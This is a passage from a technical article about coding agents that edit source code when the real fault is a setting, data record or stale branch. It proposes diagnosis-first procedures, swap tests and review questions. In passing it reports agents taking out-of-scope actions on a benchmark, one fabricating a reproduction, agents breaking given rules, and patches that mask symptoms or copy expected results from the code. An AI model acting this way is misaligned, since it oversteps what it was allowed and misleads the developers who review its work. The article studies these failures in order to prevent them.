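| Filters applied | Bugs left | Success rate of a single attempt |
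|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug filter | 39 | 21% |
| Both, keeping patches judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| Both, keeping the top-scoring quarter of patches | 25 | 35% |
| Both, keeping the top-scoring tenth of patches | 12 | 53% |

With the strictest setting, about half the patches that reached a reviewer would be correct, instead of one in nine. But the published percentages imply that the bug filter kept only 17 of the 47 bugs that the agent had fixed at least once, out of 174 in total. Used alone, the strictest patch filter would have passed only 16% of the correct patches to a reviewer.

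The value of that trade depends on how much a team values reviewers' time compared with completed repairs. The models date from 2025, and Cambronero and colleagues expected newer ones to do better. They also describe BouncerBench, a benchmark that other researchers developed at the same time to test filters for vague requests and doubtful patches.

Neither filter checks for non-code faults. The researchers assumed that every bug needed a code change, and they excluded bugs whose fix changed configuration files. The bug filter has no access to the code or the deployed settings. It might still reject some non-code faults, because it favours reports that point to a precise place in the code.

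One of the patch filter's mistakes resembles the timeout edit. A bug report asked for a different number format in a particular case, and the agent changed a constant that affected every case. The filter accepted the patch because its description of a correct fix did not restrict the change to that case.

### When a limit blocks the right repair

Some of these safeguards could make a needless source edit more likely. In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because developers can review those changes later. The timeout edit would therefore not be checked, but a change to the staging server's setting would probably go to the filter, which has rules against modifying shared resources.

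People may set the same limit. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues would not let an agent change any settings, whether on the machine or in the project. This precaution and an instruction to leave configuration alone are both sensible, because in the repeat of OverEager-Bench with GLM-4.6, Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in about 9 of the 20 tasks designed to tempt agents into changing configuration. But in the timeout case, such a rule forbids the correct repair while still allowing the agent to edit the source code.

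An agent that can't change the setting could still report that the value is wrong. However, when the filter blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way to proceed. In auto mode, the agent can edit the project's source code without approval, so it might well do that instead.

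## Diagnosis before editing: working practices and how far they have been tested

Permission rules and filters limit what an agent may do, but they don't help it find the fault. A team can help it do that by requiring a diagnosis before any edit. Researchers have tested parts of such a procedure, mostly on real code bugs or on bugs that somebody had already fixed. The other parts are based on reasoning and vendors' advice.

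### An order for the checks

In the table, "recommended" means that the case for a step rests on reasoning or advice and not on an experiment.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the failure and save the command that does it | Partly tested: on already-fixed bugs, this alone did not reduce needless edits |
| 2. Compare the branch with the main line | Partly tested: agents that checked the project's history left fixed code alone more often, which may not be cause and effect |
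| 3. Compare the settings and installed packages of a working and a failing environment | Recommended |
| 4. Run a good record and a bad one through the same code | Recommended |
| 5. Swap code and settings to see which one the failure follows | Partly tested: only the code half |
| 6. Name the cause, with "no fault" as an acceptable answer | Tested, on already-fixed bugs |
| 7. If the code is at fault, edit it and run the saved command with and without the patch | Tested, on real code bugs |

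Quick checks come first, even though the code is often the most likely cause. As an invented example, suppose the cause is the code 70% of the time, a setting 15%, a record 10% and a stale branch 5%, and that checking them takes 90, 5, 10 and 1 minutes respectively. If there is one cause and each check reliably finds it, the fastest order on average ranks the checks by probability divided by time, highest first. That order is branch, settings, records, then code, and it takes about 77 minutes on average. Starting with the code takes about 93.

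The order changes when a developer has just edited a function and its test fails, because the fault is then very likely in the code, and checking the code takes only a few minutes.

Another reason to leave the code until last is that the agents in SREGym tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found as the cause. An agent that starts by reading source files will probably find one there.

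Each check should end with a run of the program, so that the agent has a result to act on. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for places within the code, using a fairly small open model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When the agent listed likely places in advance and tried each one, it resolved 210 tasks, about the same as with blind retries (213). When it abandoned a place only after a test had ruled it out, it resolved 225. Chance could explain these differences.

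### Comparing branches, settings and records

To check for a stale branch, the agent downloads the latest main line, merges it into a scratch copy of the branch and reruns the failing command. If the failure disappears, the branch needs the same merge and no new code. Running the command on the main line alone is a weaker check, because a failure caused by the branch's own changes could also be absent there.

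The agent should compare the settings that the running programs loaded, since an environment variable or a default can override a settings file. The comparison should include installed packages, because the concert app's first failure came from missing time-zone data, which no settings file would have shown. Passwords normally differ between environments, so trying to log in is a better check than comparing them.

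Two environments often differ in many settings. If one of 16 differences is responsible, switching half of the remaining candidates at a time finds it in four runs, while trying them one by one can take 15. Halving can mislead if two settings cause the failure only in combination.

To check for a data fault, the agent runs a record that works and a record that fails through the same code with the same settings. If only the second record fails, the agent copies fields from the good record into a copy of the bad one until the copy passes. It should then count the other records with the same defect. In the concert app, too many concerts lacked coordinates for a one-off typing mistake to be the cause. But a failing record can still be valid. If the program is supposed to accept orders without a currency and one fails for that reason, the fault is in the code.

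### The swap test

A comparison may turn up a difference that is unrelated to the failure. The swap test checks for this by running two versions of the code with two sets of settings. The old code is the last version known to work, and the new code is the version that fails. The good settings come from the working environment and the bad settings from the failing one.

In the web shop example, the test can use a stand-in payment service that never responds. A run passes if the shop stops waiting after about 30 seconds.

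| | Good setting (30000) | Bad setting (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, from production | Passes: 30 seconds | Fails: 0.03 seconds |
| New code, from staging | Passes: 30 seconds | Fails: 0.03 seconds |

Both versions fail with the bad setting and pass with the good one. Changing the code makes no difference, so the setting is the cause. Other patterns lead to other conclusions:

| Which runs fail | Likely explanation |
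|---|---|
| Both runs of the new code, neither of the old | A change in the code |
| Only the new code with the bad settings | Undecided: the failure needs both |
| All four | Bad data, a fault elsewhere in the environment or an older bug in both versions |
| None | The test doesn't reproduce the failure |

A team can also use the swap test on an agent's patch by comparing the code before and after the edit. For the edit that treats `TIMEOUT` as seconds, the test would show that the failure has moved from staging's setting to production's. The test can stop after a minute and count that as a failure, rather than wait eight hours. A test that checked only whether the payment went through would miss the problem if the payment service answered promptly, because the edited code would pass with both settings and look better than the original.

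Intermittent failures need repeated runs, because a faulty combination that fails in 20% of runs still has a 4.4% chance of passing 14 times in a row.

### When the swap test can't decide

Suppose the shop's old code treats a timeout of 0 as "no limit". A new release uses a different network library, which treats 0 as "don't wait at all". The timeout is 0 in one deploy and 30000 in the others. This time the test is an ordinary payment.

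| | 30000 | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Passes | Passes |
| New code | Passes | Fails |

The failure occurs only when the new code runs with the setting at 0, so either restoring the old code or changing the setting fixes it. The right fix depends on the program's documented behavior. If 0 is documented as meaning no limit, the new release broke that behavior and the code needs fixing. If the documentation requires a positive number, the deployment had worked with 0 only by accident and its setting needs correcting. If the rule was never written down, the agent should report both options and ask which to use.

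The swap test can also identify the wrong cause. In the Hadoop case described earlier, an operator switched on a valid authorization check, which exposed an unknown bug. If the old and new versions both had the bug, both would fail with the check on and pass with it off, so the setting would appear to be the cause in the table. Before accepting that result, the agent should find out whether the program is meant to support the "bad" value.

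### Results for the code half

Mohsin and colleagues tested a method that changes only the code between two runs. The agent writes a script meant to reproduce the bug, and the search procedure runs it with the patch and again with the patch reverted. A script that fails without the patch and passes with it counts in the patch's favour. If the script passes both times, it never exercised the fault, so the patch scores zero and the search abandons that place in the code.

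The method resolved 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 47.4% when the researchers left out the reverted run. Eight ordinary attempts at each task resolved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps.

This is good evidence for running a reproduction with and without a patch when the code has a bug. But in the timeout case the method would approve the wrong edit, because staging fails without the edit and passes with it. It would do so even if an existing unit test that uses production's value of 30000 failed with the edit. When existing tests fail, the method assumes they were already failing and only lowers the patch's score from 1.2 to 1.0, which is still enough to end the search. Running the unit test on the reverted code as well would show that it passed before the edit.

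### Does asking for the root cause help?

Mohsin and colleagues also gave the agent eight sets of instructions. One required a root-cause analysis, and others called for test-driven development, defensive programming or exploring the code first. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 305 of the 500 tasks (61.0%), more than any single set of instructions achieved. The paper doesn't report separate scores for each set, so readers can't tell whether the root-cause instructions did better than the others.

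The 61.0% also can't be achieved in practice, because someone would already have to know which of the eight patches is correct. Varying the instructions may still be useful, since eight attempts by the same model with ordinary instructions included a correct patch for only about 48% of the tasks, although the two sets of runs differed in other ways.

Under the root-cause instructions, the agent may not edit until it can reproduce the failure on demand and trace it to where the program's state first goes wrong. The agent must then state a cause specific enough to be proved false, predict which inputs will fail and check the prediction. It may not hide the symptom by ignoring exceptions, substituting default values or treating the reported example as a special case.

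Most of these instructions would also work for a bad setting, but the agent is told to find a cause in "concrete lines" and then change the code. In the timeout case, an agent could trace the short wait to the line that reads `TIMEOUT` and stop there. A team that borrows the instructions should have the agent find the line, setting or record where the wrong value first appears.

Telling an agent to check its work seems to do little. In another part of the study, the agent had to assume that its finished patch was wrong and audit it up to three times, rejecting any edit that only masked a symptom. It resolved 36.8% of the tasks with these audits and 37.8% in a single attempt without them, and the audited runs took 4.6 times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. Stronger models may benefit more from them.

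### Wording the task

This sample instruction asks for a cause before a patch:

> Card payments fail in staging with a timeout error. Find the cause before you change any file. You may read the project and run it in a scratch copy. Finish with one of these results, all of which are acceptable: code, setting or environment, data, branch, no fault, undetermined. Give the evidence listed for that result. Edit source code only if the result is "code". For a setting or a record, report the current value and the value you propose, and leave the change to me.

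The instruction would come with a list of evidence:

| Result | Evidence the agent must supply |
|---|---|
| Code | A failing run on the up-to-date branch, and the documented behaviour that the code breaks with those settings and that record |
| Setting or environment | Two runs of the same code, one failing and one passing, that differ only in the suspect value or package |
| Data | The same for one field of a copied record, and a count of similar records |
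| Branch | A run that passes after merging the main line into a scratch copy |
| No fault | The commands that failed to reproduce the error, with their output |
| Undetermined | What the agent checked, and what access or answer would settle the question |

The first sentence describes a symptom. "Fix the timeout bug in the payment code" would have given the agent a location for the fault, which might well have been wrong.

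Researchers have tested only one part of this wording, the option to report that a bug is absent, and the list of acceptable results extends it. In FixedBench, giving agents this option led to fewer needless edits, but it also led them to leave more faulty code alone. Every result in the table therefore requires evidence. If only the "code" result required it, an agent could avoid work by blaming a setting.

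A person or a script should rerun the commands, since an agent can fabricate a reproduction, as Codex did for Luu. The full instruction is untested, so a team should also try it on real code bugs to see whether the agent becomes too reluctant to edit.

### Planning modes and limits on files

Claude Code and some other harnesses have a planning mode, in which the agent can read and search but can't edit until a person approves its plan. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, which suggests that people take plans more seriously. The plans may also be wrong more often.

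Plans tend to list edits, so the developer should ask for a diagnosis instead of a plan. The SREGym agents often treated a diagnosis as settled once they had written it down, so it is also worth asking for at least one rival cause and the check that ruled it out. A strictly read-only mode may interfere with a swap test, because running a program usually writes logs and temporary files. Running the test in a scratch copy that the harness deletes afterwards avoids this problem.

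The repair can then start in a new session that contains only the diagnosis and its evidence. Anthropic notes that Claude's performance gets worse as its context window fills up, and a long investigation adds many logs to it.

A team can also make the source folder read-only during the diagnosis and leave only a scratch folder writable. If the result is "code", the developer unlocks the files named in the diagnosis. The operating system should enforce the limit, because an agent that can't use the harness's editing tool may still change a file with a shell command. Alternatively, an automatic check could reject any pull request that touches source files when the recorded diagnosis is a fault in a setting or a record.

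These are only recommendations. They would delay a source edit until somebody has seen the evidence, but they can't correct a wrong diagnosis. If the agent wrongly concludes that the code reads `TIMEOUT` in the wrong unit and the developer agrees, the file still gets unlocked.

### Instruction files

Instead of repeating the instruction for every task, a team can put it in a repository instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the FixedBench researchers, compared four combinations of model and harness with and without these files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written such a file.

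| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Resolve rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | +20% |
| A model | The new tasks | −2% | +23% |
| The developers | The new tasks | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in resolve rate was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. The extra cost came from more testing, searching and reasoning. By contrast, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex agents that reported better efficiency, although that study didn't control for how the agents received the file.

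These results don't show whether a rule against needless edits works, because all the tasks needed a code change. The resolve rate could only show whether such a rule did harm.

The agents did follow instructions about tools. They used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents would therefore probably follow an instruction to run a script that compares settings. They may follow prohibitions less reliably, since Meiklejohn's agents often broke rules they had been given.

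Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to what agents need and can't find in the README. Project overviews are common in them but didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner. Stating where the current settings are is also safer than copying their values, because copies go out of date and an agent may then change working code to match them, as Codex CLI sometimes did.

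### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Both companies publish advice on limiting unrequested changes, based on experience with their own models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add extra files and unnecessary abstractions. One sample instruction limits the agent to changes that are requested or clearly necessary, and rules out error handling for situations that can't occur. Another allows file changes only when the user clearly asks for them. That would suit a request to investigate, but it would still allow edits after "fix the timeout", which is a clear request for a change.

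Some of the advice could backfire when the fault is not in the code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model can expand a task, and suggests telling it to "say so in a sentence and continue with the task as asked" when a request seems mistaken. If the developer has asked for a change to the payment code but the fault is a bad setting, an agent following this instruction would mention the setting and then edit the code anyway. A sample prompt meant to curb overthinking in Opus 4.6 tells the model to choose an approach and commit to it unless new information contradicts it, which could make an agent less likely to reconsider its first diagnosis.

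OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends stating the goal, the success criteria and the stopping conditions, which can include when to abstain or ask. It advises against prompts such as "First inspect A, then inspect B, then compare every field" unless every step is necessary. For GPT-5.5, the table of evidence may therefore work better than the seven-step procedure, because the table lets the agent choose the order. For coding agents, OpenAI advises stating explicitly what the acceptance criteria are and when to continue or ask for help.

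Newer models may need fewer instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as respecting task boundaries and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations would show an increase in needless edits only if they included tasks where the right answer is to leave the code alone. A team that wants to shorten its own instructions should test the shorter version on a few such tasks.

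### Writing down the bug condition first

Kiro, a commercial coding tool, includes diagnosis in its workflow. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox* explains that the tool first writes a bug condition, which describes exactly when the bug occurs, and a postcondition, which describes what should happen instead. It adds a hypothesis about the cause and shows all three to the developer before writing any tests or code.

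The tool then writes two sets of tests and runs them on the unfixed code. The first set covers cases that meet the bug condition. These tests should fail for the predicted reason, and if they don't, the hypothesis is wrong. The second set covers cases that don't meet the condition and records what the program does now, so that the tests catch any change the fix makes to that behavior. Kiro's vendor demonstrates the method on two bugs, including a memory leak in the messaging system RocketMQ that took a one-line fix, but doesn't compare the method with ordinary prompting.

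The method would catch the timeout edit if `TIMEOUT` were one of the test inputs. The bug condition would be "`TIMEOUT` is 30", the postcondition would be "the shop waits 30 seconds", and one of the other tests would check that 30000 still produces a 30-second wait. The agent's edit would fail that test. If the tests ran only with staging's settings, every payment would meet the bug condition, leaving no working behaviour to preserve.

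However, an agent could still pass both sets of tests with a bad patch that treats any value under 1,000 as seconds and leaves larger values alone, which would hide the bad setting. The postcondition is wrong because `TIMEOUT` is in milliseconds. A value of 30 should produce a wait of 30 milliseconds, and the code already does that. A developer who noticed this during Kiro's review step would see that the code has no bug to fix.

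### What to ask of a patch

A reviewer who sees only the changed lines can't tell whether the code was at fault. These questions bring in the missing information:

1. What was the cause, and which two runs show it?
2. If somebody reverts the patch and corrects the suspect setting or record, does the failure return?
3. What does the patch do with the values that other deploys use?
4. Does it ignore an error, fill in a default or skip a record, and who decided that this was right?
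5. Is a setting or record still wrong, and who will correct it?
6. Does the new test's expected result come from the requirement, or from what the patched code returns?

The second question is the most useful for the timeout because its answer would show that the edit was unnecessary. The sixth is based on the audit instructions by Mohsin and colleagues, who describe copying the expected answer from the current code as the most common way for a wrong patch to pass review.

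Passing tests that the agent wrote itself are weak evidence that its fix is correct. Before any extra training, tests written by the model in that study accepted 30% of wrong repairs and rejected 32% of correct ones. After training that rewarded the model for tests that caught wrong repairs, the figures fell to 12.6% and 20%. All of those repairs were for code bugs, so the figures may differ for patches that mask a bad setting.

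A typo doesn't need all six questions. They matter most when the failure appears in only one environment or with only some records, or when the patch adds a fallback.

### When to change the code as well

Correcting the setting is sometimes not enough, because somebody could make the same mistake again. A defensive code change is then worth adding if the program can recognize the bad value without guessing, report it clearly and still handle valid values as before. The table compares four possible changes to the shop's code.

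| Code change | With 30 | With 30000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the value as seconds | Waits 30 seconds | Waits 30,000 seconds | Masks the fault and breaks production |
| Treat values under 1,000 as seconds | Waits 30 seconds | Waits 30 seconds | Masks the fault, and turns an intended 500 milliseconds into 500 seconds |
| Replace values under 1,000 with 30000 | Waits 30 seconds | Waits 30 seconds | Masks the fault and overrides any short timeout that somebody wanted |
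| Refuse to start with a value under 1,000 | Stops with a message | Waits 30 seconds | Exposes the fault |

Only the last change is a good addition, and only if no deploy needs a timeout shorter than a second. A test suite might use 50 milliseconds on purpose. An upper limit would also catch a mistyped value such as 30000000.

The check belongs where the program reads its settings. In their defensive-programming instructions, Mohsin and colleagues likewise put checks at the entry point rather than throughout the code, and they count a check that rejects a valid input as a new bug. Anthropic's sample instruction allows validation only at system boundaries, such as user input and external services. Settings also come from outside the program, but an agent might treat those examples as a complete list and leave the check out, so the developer should ask for it explicitly.

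A default value can also be right if someone with the authority to decide has chosen it. If the shop's owners know that every order imported before a certain date was in US dollars, the program can fill in that currency for those orders. The agent shouldn't make that decision itself.

The correction and the defensive check should be separate changes. Staging can then work as soon as somebody corrects the value, while the check goes through review and reaches the other deploys with the next release. Before that release, the team should compare the check's limits with every deploy's current value, or the check could stop a working deploy.
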